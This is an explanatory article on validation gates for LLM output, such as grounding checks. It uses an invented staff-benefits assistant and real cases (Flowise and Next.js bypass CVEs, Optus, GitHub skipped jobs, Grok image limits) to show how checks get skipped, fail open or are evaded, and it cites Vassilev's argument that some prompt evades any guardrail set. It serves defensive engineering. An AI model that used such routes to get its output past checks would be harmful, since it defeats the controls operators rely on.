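# Testing validation gates for bypass routes in AI deployments

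## Validation gates and grounding checks in an AI deployment

A validation gate is the part of a software system that examines content and holds it back if it fails. Companies that deploy language models use gates to stop answers that leak personal data, break a policy or lack support in the company's own documents. A gate consists of a checker, which examines the content and returns a verdict, and wiring, which carries the content to the checker, waits for the verdict and acts on it. A company can buy a checker from a cloud provider but has to build the wiring itself, and a fault in the wiring lets content out unexamined however good the checker is.

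A grounding check tests whether the source passages supplied with an answer support it. It suits systems that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. Models in these systems still sometimes state things that the documents do not contain, and the grounding check is meant to catch those statements before anyone reads them.

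### One request, from question to answer

Suppose an employee opens her company's staff-benefits assistant in a browser and asks how much unused leave she can carry into next year. The web page is an entrance, meaning an interface or job through which a request can start. The handler, the code that deals with incoming questions, searches the company's benefits documents and retrieves a few passages, one of which allows five days of carry-over with a manager's written approval. It puts the passages and the question into a prompt, and the model writes an answer.

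The handler now sends the passages, the question and the answer to the grounding check. If the answer passes, the handler delivers it to the browser; otherwise, the employee sees a preset message. Delivery is the release point, where an answer or action leaves the system and takes effect. The whole path from the employee's question to that delivery is one route.

The model writes its answer from the retrieved passages, and the check compares the answer against those same passages. AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business) presents its own grounding check for use with retrieval in this way. AWS's tutorial *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* shows what happens when an answer fails the check. The source data contained nothing about quantum computing, but the model produced an answer on the subject anyway, and the preset message replaced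 it.

The verdict itself comes from a comparison of numbers. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the check gives each answer a grounding score, for whether it follows from the source, and a relevance score, for whether it addresses the question. The operator sets a minimum for each, anywhere between 0 and 0.99. With both at 0.7, an answer that scores below 0.7 on either one fails. AWS illustrates this with a source that names London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan, and a question about Japan. The answer "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score. "The capital of UK is London" is true and grounded, but it gets a low relevance score. A banking example comes closer to the mistakes that matter in practice: the source gives 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments, and the answer offers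 23.99% as the card's transaction charge. The figure is in the source, attached to something else. (Products differ in what they accept as input and in what they can detect.)

A grounding score does not block an answer by itself. In AWS's configuration, the operator chooses an action for each filter. BLOCK replaces a failing answer with the preset message. NONE, according to AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, takes no action and returns the detection information in a trace, so the employee still sees the bad answer. An owner who finds grounding scores in the logs knows the checker ran but still has to find out whether any code acts on them.

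### Bypass and evasion

A bad answer can get past a gate by evasion or by bypass, and the repairs have almost nothing in common.

In evasion, bad content goes through the checker, which wrongly approves it. Suppose the model tells the employee that she can carry over five days but omits the condition that her manager must approve. The checker compares this with the passage, which does mention the five days, and scores the answer at 0.81. That is high enough to pass, so she receives a misleading answer.

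A bypass occurs when content reaches a release point without the system having checked that exact content and obeyed the verdict. Suppose the same company also emails its staff a nightly digest of benefits information, and one night the model writes in it that ten days carry over. The checker would have scored that sentence far below the threshold, but the code that sends the email never calls the checker.

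A better checker or a higher threshold might have caught the missing condition, but neither would have changed the email, because someone would first have to find the code that sends it and route it through the checker. Published accuracy figures for a checker don't help either, because they cover only the answers it received, and the harm from a gap depends on what passes through unchecked.

The definition of bypass covers more than checks that never run. Because it includes the word "obeyed", it covers the NONE setting, where the check returns a verdict but no code acts on it. The phrase "on the content released" means it also covers a system that checks a draft and then sends out a rewritten version.

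### Where a check can be attached, and who can leave it out

The simplest place to put a grounding check is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each question. The operator adds a line telling the model to answer only from the passages supplied. There is no separate checker, so the check works only if the model follows that line. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, advises against treating the system prompt as a security control. Text in a user's input can override the operator's instructions (prompt injection), and even behaviour trained into a model is not guaranteed. OWASP prefers an independent system that inspects the output. A check in the prompt can fail on any answer where the model doesn't follow the instruction, when a user overrides it, or when a developer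 writes a new prompt without it.

A wrapper in application code is a function that calls the model, then the checker, and returns the answer only if it passes. Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, makes this easy with an operation named ApplyGuardrail, which lets application code submit a source, a question and an answer for checking without invoking a model. But the check only runs if developers use the wrapper. A developer who builds a new feature that calls the model directly skips the check, probably by accident, and the feature will still work in testing.

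Web middleware is code that a web framework runs before the page or function a request is addressed to. One file can cover a whole site, so it seems a good place for a check. In the framework Next.js, which now calls this layer Proxy, a setting called a matcher can limit it to certain paths, such as only those under "/about" in an example from Next.js. A route can be missed if someone omits it when editing the matcher or adds a page at an address the pattern doesn't cover. Clerk, which sells login software for such sites, warns that middleware patterns cannot reliably protect Server Functions, because callers reach them by an identifier instead of a path. Next.js also cautions against using Proxy as a full authorization solution. Both warnings concern logins and permissions, but a content check run in the same layer has the same gaps.

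A gateway is a separate server that stands between a company's applications and its models. Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure the AI Gateway* describes it as a single control point for security policies, rate limits and content inspection. Without one, it says, each agent connects directly to its model endpoint, the network address at which the model takes requests. Microsoft tells architects that they must choose whether applications connect directly or through a gateway. Even when a gateway exists, any client with the endpoint's address and working credentials can bypass it unless the network prevents this, so Microsoft recommends network rules that admit only the gateway to the model's private endpoint. With those rules in place, the network's administrators can still bypass the gateway, and so can any team that opens an account with a different model provider.

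The provider's own service can also run the check, but whether a developer can bypass it depends on who switches it on. If the calling application names the guardrail (AWS's word for a configured set of checks) in each request, a developer can skip the check by omitting the name. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes a stricter arrangement, generally available since April 2026, that lets an administrator impose a guardrail on every Bedrock model call in an account or across an organisation. Where the organisation, the account and the request each specify a guardrail, Bedrock applies all of them and the most restrictive control takes precedence, so a developer can add to the imposed check but cannot weaken it.

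That shifts the ability to omit a guardrail to the administrator, who can do so by accident in several ways. Administrators can exclude particular models, and they must set up account-level enforcement separately in every region. They also choose between a "Comprehensive" mode, which guards whole prompts, and a "Selective" mode, which relies on callers to tag the parts that need guarding. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), written while the feature was in preview, advises administrators to set the corresponding option to "ignore" so that member accounts cannot exempt part of their input by tagging. The sample policy directly below that advice sets the option to "honor", so anyone who copies it gets the permissive setting. The enforcement also covers only Bedrock calls, so it does not check answers from models hosted elsewhere.

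The last place to enforce the gate is the release point, where the code that returns the response, sends the email or carries out the action blocks any content without a passing verdict. This check applies whichever model wrote the text, and even if a developer forgot the wrapper. Someone can omit it only by changing the release point or building a new one. However, a system with five ways of delivering an answer needs the check in all five.

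### The reference monitor and complete mediation

Computer security researchers have faced this problem before. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a panel working for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel assumed that one of these users might be hostile and able to write programs. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

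Anderson also concluded that if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. He applied this rule to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell machine. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call on the operating system's supervisor for input and output. Most of the supervisor ran with that confinement switched off, so the system did not always invoke the check. Anderson also rejected treating the supervisor itself as the check, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big for anyone to verify.

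Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles. One of them, complete mediation, is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." They meant this to hold during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal operation. They were also wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the facts behind it may have changed. A benefits assistant would have this problem if it reused an answer that was checked last month against a policy the company has since rewritten.

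Saltzer and Schroeder also explained why faults that leave improper paths open last so long. Normal use doesn't include attempts to take those paths, so nobody notices they are open, whereas people complain within the day when a mechanism wrongly refuses them. They pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a guard at its door. In an AI deployment, the door is the release point, and complete mediation means that every route to every release point passes through the gate.

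The analogy with a reference monitor is weaker on the third requirement, that the mechanism can be verified. An analyst can verify a monitor that looks up permissions in a list, but a grounding check scores free text, and nobody can test it on every answer a model might write. The code that calls the checker, reads the verdict and withholds the answer can still be short and simple enough to verify in full. OWASP similarly says that critical controls must be deterministic, auditable and independent of the model.

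### The staff-benefits assistant

The invented company's assistant has six entrances. Three either are APIs, which let other software send requests, or use one behind the scenes. The company added its grounding check in application code, as a wrapper inside a handler that four of the entrances share.

| Entrance | What starts a request | Does the grounding check run? |
|---|---|---|
| Web chat | An employee types a question in a browser | Yes, in the shared handler |
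| Current mobile API | The company's phone app | Yes, in the shared handler |
| Partner API | An outside firm's software | Yes, in the shared handler |
| Staff console | A member of the company's support staff | Yes, unless someone turns on "skip check" |
| Nightly email digest | A scheduled job | Never |
| Old mobile API | Nothing in normal use, though the service still runs | Never |

The "skip check" option on the console is off by default, but the console still has two routes, one through the gate and one around it. By Anderson's rule, everyone who can change the option is part of the security apparatus. The digest and the old mobile API do not use the shared handler, so improving the check inside it does not affect them. Someone is more likely to notice the missing check in the digest, because staff receive its unchecked text every night and may eventually query a wrong figure. The old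 API releases unchecked model output only when someone sends it a request.

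## Why a check that can be skipped gives no guarantee

A company that buys or builds a checker usually gets a catch rate with it, such as 98%. Someone measured that rate by giving the checker answers they had already judged and calculating the share of unsupported ones it rejected. The owner of a deployment needs to know what share of unsupported answers reach people, which also depends on whether answers can bypass the checker.

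### Three conditions

The system's catch rate equals the checker's only if three conditions hold. The check must run on every route (complete mediation), the system must obey the verdict, and the content it releases must be the content that was checked. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. Live answers must also resemble the test answers, but that requirement concerns the checker itself and would apply even if all three conditions held.

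A newspaper's editors can check their own pages carefully and still publish errors in material they don't review. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a summer reading list that credited real authors with invented books. A writer had used AI to produce it, and according to Fortune (2025) more than half of the books did not exist. The list arrived in a supplement that the paper's owner had licensed from King Features, a distributor belonging to the publisher Hearst. In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, a spokesman for the owner said that nobody at the company had reviewed the supplement, and that it had not historically reviewed inserts from that supplier. He said this was mainly because the material came from a newspaper publisher (quoted in Willison, 2025). An editor who looked up a few of the titles would probably have caught the problem.

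In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, as described in Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality*, found that the car's software had determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed to make an emergency stop. A test of the software's ability to recognise an emergency would have counted this as a success, but the system did not act on it, because Uber had not enabled emergency braking under computer control. Uber wanted to avoid erratic driving and relied on the person behind the wheel to step in, though the Los Angeles Times (2018) noted that the system had no way of alerting her. The preliminary report did not determine who was at fault, but KQED quotes its finding that every part of the self-driving system was "operating normally" and had logged no faults.

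To illustrate the remaining condition, suppose an employee uses her phone to ask the benefits assistant about leave, and the model correctly answers that she can carry over five days with her manager's written approval. The answer passes the check, and the handler acts on the verdict. The phone app then uses a second model to shorten the answer for a notification, which reads "All your unused leave carries over." The checker would have rejected that sentence, but it received only the original answer.

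### When nobody chooses the route

Most unsupported answers are accidents. The model makes a mistake, and the answer goes out by whichever route the request happened to use. In these cases, the owner can estimate the damage from a gap by counting the unsupported answers that pass through it.

Suppose the assistant's model produces 1,000 unsupported answers, spread evenly over its traffic, and 3% of that traffic goes through the nightly digest, which skips the checker. The digest releases all 30 of its unsupported answers. The checker catches 98% of the other 970 and misses about 19. In total, the system releases about 49 unsupported answers, 30 of them through the digest.

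The company could respond by improving the checker, by routing the digest through the checker it already has, or by doing both.

| What the company does | Escape by the digest | Missed by the checker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | about 19 | about 49 |
| Raises the catch rate to 99.5% | 30 | about 5 | about 35 |
| Routes the digest through the existing checker | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 0 | 5 | 5 |

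Improving the checker from 98% to 99.5% means removing three-quarters of its misses, which may take a lot of work. That would still leave more escapes than closing the digest would, and even a perfect checker would leave 30.

The general formula is short. Let N be the number of unsupported answers, u the share of them that leaves unchecked, and m the checker's miss rate. Then

escapes = N × [u + (1 − u) × m]

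Unchecked answers account for more escapes than the checker's misses when u is greater than m ÷ (1 + m). That threshold is just under 2% of unsupported answers for a checker that catches 98%, and about 0.5% for one that catches 99.5%. As a company improves its checker, smaller gaps become the main source of escapes, so the company has more reason to look for unchecked routes.

The share u also covers the other two conditions, so it includes answers that failed the check but went out anyway and answers that a program rewrote after the check. An owner who counts only the routes without a checker will underestimate u.

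Staff who went through the checker's records by hand would find 970 unsupported answers and about 951 rejections, which matches the advertised catch rate of 98%. The catch rate for the whole system is about 95%, because another 30 unsupported answers never reached the checker and so are missing from its records.

The even spread is an assumption, and it might well not hold for a real digest. An employee's question narrows the answer to one topic, while a digest has to summarise whatever is in the documents, so the model may make more mistakes in the digest. If it made them twice as often, the digest would produce about 58 of every 1,000 unsupported answers, and the total number of escapes would rise to about 77. Counting answers also understates the harm, because a mistake in the digest goes to everyone on the mailing list rather than to one employee in the chat.

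### When someone chooses the route

The old mobile API doesn't affect that calculation because it carries no normal traffic. It starts to matter when someone chooses a route on purpose. That person may want an official-looking statement that ten days of leave carry over, or may be a well-meaning developer whose new feature keeps receiving the preset message and who finds that the old API "works better".

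If the checkers along a route fail independently, the probability that a bad answer escapes is the product of their miss rates. With a single checker that misses 2% of bad answers, the probability is 0.02. Adding a second checker that misses 5% lowers it to 0.02 × 0.05, or one in a thousand. Independence means that the second checker is no more likely to miss a bad answer that the first missed than any other bad answer. Two checkers built on similar models may well make the same mistakes. At worst, the second misses every bad answer that the first misses, and the probability stays at 0.02.

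A route with no checks has no miss rates to multiply. A product with no factors equals 1 by convention, which is correct here because every bad answer sent along that route gets through.

For ordinary traffic, the owner averages these probabilities over the routes, weighting each by its share of the bad answers. Someone who can choose will take the route with the highest probability, so the figure that matters is the maximum:

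worst case = the largest value, over all routes open to that person, of m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ

where m₁ to mₖ are the miss rates of the checks on the route. While the old mobile API is running, the worst case for anyone who can reach it is 1. It adds nothing to the average, because nobody normally uses it, and it alone is enough to push the worst case as high as it can go. A second checker in the shared handler would make web chat twenty times safer if the two were independent, and the worst case would stay at 1.

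When an owner decides which gap to close first, it matters which routes are open to each person. A stranger cannot normally send a question through the digest, and only support staff can use the console's "skip check" option. Closing the old API would therefore lower the worst case for a stranger to 0.02, but the worst case for a support worker who can use that option would still be 1.

That 0.02 is the chance for one typical bad answer, and a persistent person can try again. If attempts were independent, 35 of them would give a better than even chance of at least one success. But the checker would record the rejected answers, which gives the company a chance to notice. On the unchecked route, the first attempt works and the checker records nothing.

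Login security provides some evidence that people who want to get past a check look for a route that avoids it. Multi-factor authentication asks a user for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. In *New tools to block legacy authentication in your organization*, Weinert (2020) reported that this makes an account more than 99.9% less likely to be compromised, but that older mail protocols cannot enforce it. In Microsoft's data, more than 99% of password spray attacks, which try a few common passwords on many accounts, used such protocols. So did more than 97% of credential stuffing attacks, which reuse passwords stolen from other sites. Microsoft (2019) had already warned that even when a company requires the second proof for most uses, attackers will look for outdated browsers and mail programs that get around it.

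Weinert also reported that organisations that had switched the old protocols off had 67% fewer compromised accounts than those that had left them on. Organisations that turn off old protocols probably take other precautions too, which may explain some of the difference. The percentages for the two kinds of attack count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Even so, they show that an owner who estimated a protocol's risk from its share of ordinary logins could have been badly wrong.

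In a more recent example from AI, xAI restricted image generation for most users on the social network X in January 2026, after widespread condemnation of sexualised images made with its chatbot Grok. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still let people generate pictures without a subscription. About a week later, X announced further limits on Grok within X. Matthews (2026) noted that the announcement did not mention the standalone Grok site, and quoted a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics who could still produce images there that Grok on X would not. Neither article reports how many people switched, but anyone who wanted the blocked images could use the other site.

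### Evasion has no complete cure

Closing every bypass still leaves evasion, which some researchers argue can never be fully eliminated. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, argues that some prompt can defeat any given finite set of guardrails. His argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

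Vassilev's proof assumes an idealised system that accepts text prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy makes some of those prompts unacceptable. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because adding harmless text to one produces another, longer unacceptable prompt. He treats the guardrails as a checker, a program that confirms a statement only if it is true and has a proof the program can verify.

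1. Choose a number n. For an unacceptable prompt x, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
3. Now write a search program that tries every unacceptable prompt with every possible proof, in order of length, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker confirms the statement.
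4. The search program is short. The number n appears in it once and takes up about log₂ n bits, and the rest has a fixed length. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. If the search program ever output a prompt, a program shorter than n bits would have produced that prompt, and the statement the checker had just confirmed would be false. So the checker can never confirm the statement for any unacceptable prompt, although it is true for infinitely many.

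Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy goes further than the proof. The proof shows that the checker cannot confirm a fact about the length of the programs that output a prompt. It does not show that such a checker must also fail to determine whether the prompt breaks the policy. A gate that rejects every prompt is a counterexample to the broad conclusion, because nothing can evade it, although it would be unusable. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches a similar result from assumptions that rule out such a gate. It concludes that no defence wrapped around a model can eliminate every failure if the defence is continuous (roughly, it treats similar prompts similarly) and preserves the system's usefulness.

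Real systems limit the length of a prompt, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev's second theorem covers this case and also assumes that there are far fewer guardrails than potentially adversarial prompts. The obstacle here seems more practical than logical, because a complete list of unacceptable prompts would be a finite and perfect check, but nobody could compile one. Vassilev says that there are not enough resources on Earth to test every string that fits into a modern model's input.

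Vassilev applies the argument to systems that check the model's output as well as to those that check the prompt, so it is meant to cover grounding checks. The proof's conclusion is only that a successful prompt exists, and it gives an attacker no method of finding one. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time, which makes the conclusion easier to believe than the proof alone does. In NIST's account of the paper, he advises defenders to keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update the guardrails against them and prepare to recover quickly when one gets through. The aim is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have.

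Bypass routes are an easier problem, because the code that enforces a verdict, unlike the checker, can be simple enough to verify in full. The release points are also finite, and the company or its suppliers built them. In principle, engineers can remove every bypass by design if they know about all the release points and control who can add another.

A company that made its check impossible to skip could guarantee that every answer it released had passed. It still could not guarantee that every answer was supported by its sources, because the check would pass some unsupported answers.

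### What a check with gaps is still worth

Someone might object that this standard is too high. Security engineers often rely on defence in depth, which means using several imperfect protections so that one may stop what another misses. On this view, a check that some requests can skip still catches honest mistakes, makes deliberate abuse harder and adds to the company's other protections.

The objection is right about honest mistakes, and the earlier figures support it. With the digest unchecked, the gate still stops about 951 of every 1,000 unsupported answers. An owner who removed it because it was incomplete would release all 1,000. Controls meant only for accidents also have a long history. Anderson observed in 1972 that the designers of commercial computers had expected a benign environment, so they built controls to contain accidents and errors. He objected to relying on those controls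 against a hostile user.

An owner who cares only about accidents may be right to leave some gaps for later. If a route carries 0.1% of unsupported answers, closing it prevents about one escape per 1,000 unsupported answers, while halving the checker's 2% miss rate prevents about ten. This owner would close the old mobile API last, because it carries no unsupported answers.

The claim that a check makes abuse harder holds only if the check makes the easiest route harder. Suppose the company spends heavily on the shared handler, until a person would need a month of trial and error to get a false statement past the checker in web chat. If the same person can get that statement from the old API in an afternoon, abuse still takes only an afternoon. The extra spending protects against people who don't know about the old API, but only until they find out. NIST's goal of putting attacks beyond attackers'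 means likewise depends on the easiest route.

Adding more checks has a similar limitation. Two checks multiply each other's effect when a request has to pass both. A second check in the shared handler would do nothing for the digest or the old API. To help with the digest, the check would have to be on the digest's path, such as in the code that sends the email.

So the objection supports a claim about rates. After measuring, the company could honestly report that about 5% of all unsupported answers escaped in a given month, when 3% of them left by the digest. That figure would be useful, and for many internal tools it may be good enough. But it holds only for that mix of traffic. If the digest became more popular and its share rose to 10%, about 118 of every 1,000 unsupported answers would escape instead of 49, with no change to the checker. The figure also doesn't apply to someone who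 has found the old API, because that person decides which route the bad answer takes.

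## How checks come to be skipped

Engineers seldom create bypass routes deliberately. The benefits assistant has an unchecked mobile API because the company left the old API running after launching a new one. Its digest goes unchecked because whoever wrote that job didn't need the shared handler. Routes like these have seven common causes, and each leaves signs that an auditor can look for in code, settings or logs.

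Most of the documented cases involve logins, permissions or software releases rather than AI answers, because public advisories and court filings describe those faults in detail. The components that failed do the same job as those that connect a grounding check to the rest of a system.

### A second entrance lacks the check

Developers usually add a check to the entry point they are working on. Later the company opens another entry point to the same function, such as a second web domain or a new version of an API, and has to protect that one too. If each entry point has its own copy of the check, each copy can break separately, and someone who repairs one may not know about the others.

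Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, alleges that something like this happened at the telecoms company Optus. In September 2022 an attacker obtained the personal information of more than 9.5 million current and former customers. ACMA has sued Optus in the Federal Court, alleging that it failed to protect the confidentiality of that information.

*Optus breach allegedly enabled by access control coding error* (Crozier, 2024) describes the statement of claim filed by ACMA, the regulator. It alleges that a code change weakened one of the access controls on the API the attacker used, enough for an outsider to get past it. Light Reading's *Optus domain unsecured for four years led to data breach* dates the error to September 2018. Callers could reach the API through two web domains, which ACMA calls the main domain and the target domain. Optus found and fixed the error on the main domain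 in August 2021. According to the claim, as quoted by Cyber Daily, it did not "detect or fix that same issue" on the target domain, which had been dormant since 2017 but still accepted requests from the internet. The attack came 13 months after the repair, and Optus took the API endpoint offline only after discovering the breach.

ACMA also alleges that Optus had at least three chances to realise that the error affected both domains. Optus has confirmed the coding error but says it did not know of the vulnerability. It also says the attacker avoided detection by imitating normal customer activity from tens of thousands of internet addresses. Optus said it would defend the case. Insurance Journal (2025) reports a separate suit by the privacy regulator, which alleges one breach of the law for each of 9.5 million customers. Optus can still contest the allegations in both cases.

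Earlier reports described the API as having no authentication. If ACMA's version is right, a list of Optus's controls could have shown the target domain as protected, and only a test of that domain would have shown that it wasn't.

Old versions of an API create the same risk without a second domain. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines, lets callers reach the same object through more than one version of its API. Before it creates, changes or deletes an object, it can send the request to an outside service called an admission webhook, which may refuse it. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* explains that the webhook receives only requests that match criteria the operator has defined. A rule that names only the current version can therefore miss a request that arrives through an older one, so Cai's *Admission Webhooks Configuration and Debugging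 Best Practices* tells operators to intercept every version of an object.

An auditor may find the first sign of a bypass in the repair records, where a ticket lists only one address for a function that is available at two. Another sign is an address that still works although almost nobody uses it, such as that of the assistant's old mobile API.

### The check and the router read an address differently

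When a request reaches a web application, a component called the router reads its address and picks the function that will handle it. A check in middleware often reads the address too, to decide whether the request needs checking. If the router and the middleware read addresses by different rules, the middleware can let a request through unchecked and the router can then send it to a protected function.

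Flowise, a low-code tool for building language-model applications, had this fault in its login check. *CVE-2024-31621*, an entry in the security company Miggo's database, traces it to a case-sensitive text comparison (CVE numbers identify publicly known software flaws). The middleware decided whether to demand a login by looking for a particular string in the address, and it distinguished capital from small letters, while the router did not. A request could therefore reach the protected part of the API without a login if its address used different capitalization.

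Wiz's *CVE-2024-31621* rates the flaw's severity at 7.6 out of 10 and describes the consequence as remote attackers running their own code. The fix made the comparison case-insensitive. Wiz lists versions 1.6.2 and earlier as affected, while Miggo lists all versions before 1.8.1, so owners of old installations would be safer assuming the wider range.

The fix resolved one difference between how the middleware and the router read addresses, but the application still read each address twice. The two readings can also differ over a trailing slash or encoded characters. Later that year, *CVE-2024-8181* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, recorded another Flowise authentication bypass, in version 1.8.2, that let someone without an account use the API as an administrator.

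Suppose the benefits company moved its grounding check into middleware and set it to run on addresses that begin with "/answers". The check would work in every test that used the developers' spelling of the address. But the router, which probably came from a different supplier, might accept other spellings, and requests that used them could skip the check. An auditor reading the code should look for a check that compares the address as plain text, or one that keeps its own list of addresses separate from the router's. In the logs, a bypass would appear as a function that ran under two spellings of its address, with entries from the checker for only one of them.

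### The caller can influence whether the check runs

Developers sometimes mark a request so that later code won't check it again, which saves time or prevents a loop. The marker does no harm while only the system's own code can add it, but it becomes a bypass when the system accepts it from outside.

Next.js contained a bypass of this kind until March 2025. One request inside an application can trigger another, and if each runs the middleware, the application can end up in an endless loop. Next.js prevented this with an internal header, a labelled line of information that travels with a request. In a notice archived by Openwall (2025), the developers explained that a request could use this header to skip the middleware, including any login check in it. The notice lists self-hosted applications as affected. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-29927* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.1 out of 10. Owners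 who couldn't install the fix were told to block outside requests carrying the header before they reached the application.

Vercel's *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025) describes how the company, which develops Next.js, handled reports of the flaw. Researchers disclosed it on 27 February, but their first message covered only the old 12.x versions, so Vercel gave it a lower priority. On 1 March they reported that more recent versions were affected too. Vercel fixed version 14 on 17 March and version 15 on 18 March, then published its advisory on 21 March. The fix for version 12, which the first message had covered, came last, on 23 March, so users of that version had no fixed release to install for two days after the flaw was made public.

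Other products let callers influence checks through a documented feature. KEDA, an add-on that adjusts how many copies of a program Kubernetes runs, uses admission webhooks to reject faulty configurations. KEDA's *Admission Webhooks* explains that an annotation, a note attached to the configuration, turns off one of these validations. Whoever writes a configuration can therefore exempt it from that check, though KEDA warns that doing so exposes the system to potential risks.

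Sometimes the caller can supply the verdict too. On GitHub, where many companies store their code, a status check shows whether a proposed change has passed its tests. GitHub's *Status checks* notes that anyone with permission to write to a repository can set the state of any status check in it. A developer with that permission could mark their own change as having passed. (Amazon Bedrock's optional guardrails and input tags likewise leave part of the decision to the calling application.)

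The benefits assistant could develop this fault through its staff console. The simplest way to build the "skip check" option is to have the console add a field to the request, which the shared handler reads. That handler also serves web chat, the mobile app and the partner API. Unless it confirms that the field came from the console and that the sender is on the support staff, an outside firm's software could include the field and get an unchecked answer.

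In the code, the sign of a check that can be skipped is a condition that comes before the call to the checker and depends on something in the request. Names such as "internal", "debug" or "already checked" deserve particular attention. Outside requests with markers that only the company's own software should add may also appear in logs at the edge of the company's network.

### No verdict counts as a pass

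A checker can return a pass or a fail, but it returns nothing if it crashes, takes too long or never starts. Developers who overlook this third outcome may write code that holds an answer if the verdict is "fail" and releases it otherwise, including when there is no verdict. When the checker is working, this code behaves exactly like code that releases an answer only if the verdict is "pass".

| What the checker does | Code that holds only on "fail" | Code that releases only on "pass" |
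|---|---|---|
| Returns "pass" | Releases the answer | Releases the answer |
| Returns "fail" | Holds the answer | Holds the answer |
| Crashes or takes too long | Releases the answer | Holds the answer |
| Never starts | Releases the answer | Holds the answer |

Engineers say the first version fails open and the second fails closed. Ordinary tests with good and bad answers cover only the top two rows, so they give the same results for both versions.

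GitHub's status checks fail open when a job is skipped. A company can require certain checks to pass before developers can merge a change into the main version of the code. According to GitHub, however, a skipped job reports its status as "Success" and doesn't prevent merging, even when the check is required. A company that relies on these checks to test every new prompt before deployment could therefore merge an untested one.

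GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* explains that if a filter skips an entire automated workflow, the required check stays "Pending" and blocks the merge. If a condition skips a single job, which is one task within the workflow, that job reports success and doesn't block the merge, even though its tests never ran. The two settings are easy to confuse because both look like ways to avoid running unnecessary tests.

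A failed test can lead to a passing check. Many teams run several tests and then a final job that depends on them, and make only the final job compulsory. When a test fails, GitHub skips the final job without reporting it as failed, so the merge may go ahead. GitHub's remedy is an instruction that makes the final job run regardless of the earlier results, so it can check those results and report a failure.

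Pantsbuild's *Skipping GitHub Actions jobs without breaking branch protection* (2022) describes how a team ran into these rules. The developers of this open-source build tool wanted to skip tests on changes that touched only the documentation. GitHub's filters could skip a workflow for those changes but could not start a substitute workflow only for them, so the team put a condition on the job instead. The team then found that GitHub counts a job skipped by a condition as successful, so it could not simply require a job named "Merge OK". The version of that job for documentation changes would be skipped on any other change, and GitHub would count the skip as approval.

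CircleCI, a service that runs tests for code stored elsewhere, reported skipped jobs as failures, unlike GitHub. In *Skipped Status Will Now Return Success* (2025), it announced that it would report them as successes to match GitHub, but it then postponed the change after feedback from users. The change would have stopped some compulsory checks from blocking merges, even though no customer had edited a setting.

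Operators of Kubernetes admission webhooks choose explicitly, through a setting called failurePolicy, what happens when the webhook doesn't answer. "Fail" rejects the request, and "Ignore" lets it through. Gatekeeper, a tool that enforces a company's policies through such a webhook, defaults to "Ignore", as does KEDA. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* says that the policies aren't enforced while the webhook is down, and that a later audit should find whatever got in.

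Operators can have a good reason to let requests through when a check is down. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* retells an outage in which a webhook set to "Fail" stopped working. Kubernetes then rejected every request the webhook should have examined, including those needed to restart it, so the system could not recover by itself. An operator who has been through that may reasonably prefer a few hours without policy checks.

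The case for failing open is weaker for answers about leave. If the benefits assistant holds its answers while the checker is down, employees see the preset message and ask a colleague instead. Gatekeeper's fallback, a later audit, also suits infrastructure better than answers. Someone can remove a misconfigured program when an audit finds it the next day, but an employee may have booked a holiday based on a wrong answer before the audit finds it.

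In application code, the fault is usually in the error handling. For example, a block may catch any error from the checker, log it and return the answer anyway. An auditor can also compare the number of checker verdicts with the number of released answers over time. If verdicts drop to zero for twenty minutes while released answers stay level, the system fails open.

### The verdict arrives after release

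Language models produce text a small piece at a time, and many applications stream it, displaying each piece as it arrives. Users like streaming because they can start reading at once. If a check needs a longer stretch of text, the developer must either delay the stream or let users read unchecked text.

Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes both options for models on its Azure service. By default, Azure collects a chunk of text, runs its content filters on it and sends it only if it passes. In the optional Asynchronous Filter mode, Azure sends the text immediately while the filters run. If a filter finds a violation, the stream stops, but the signal may come up to about 1,000 characters after the offending text. These filters look for harmful or copyrighted material, but a late verdict on grounding would cause the same problem.

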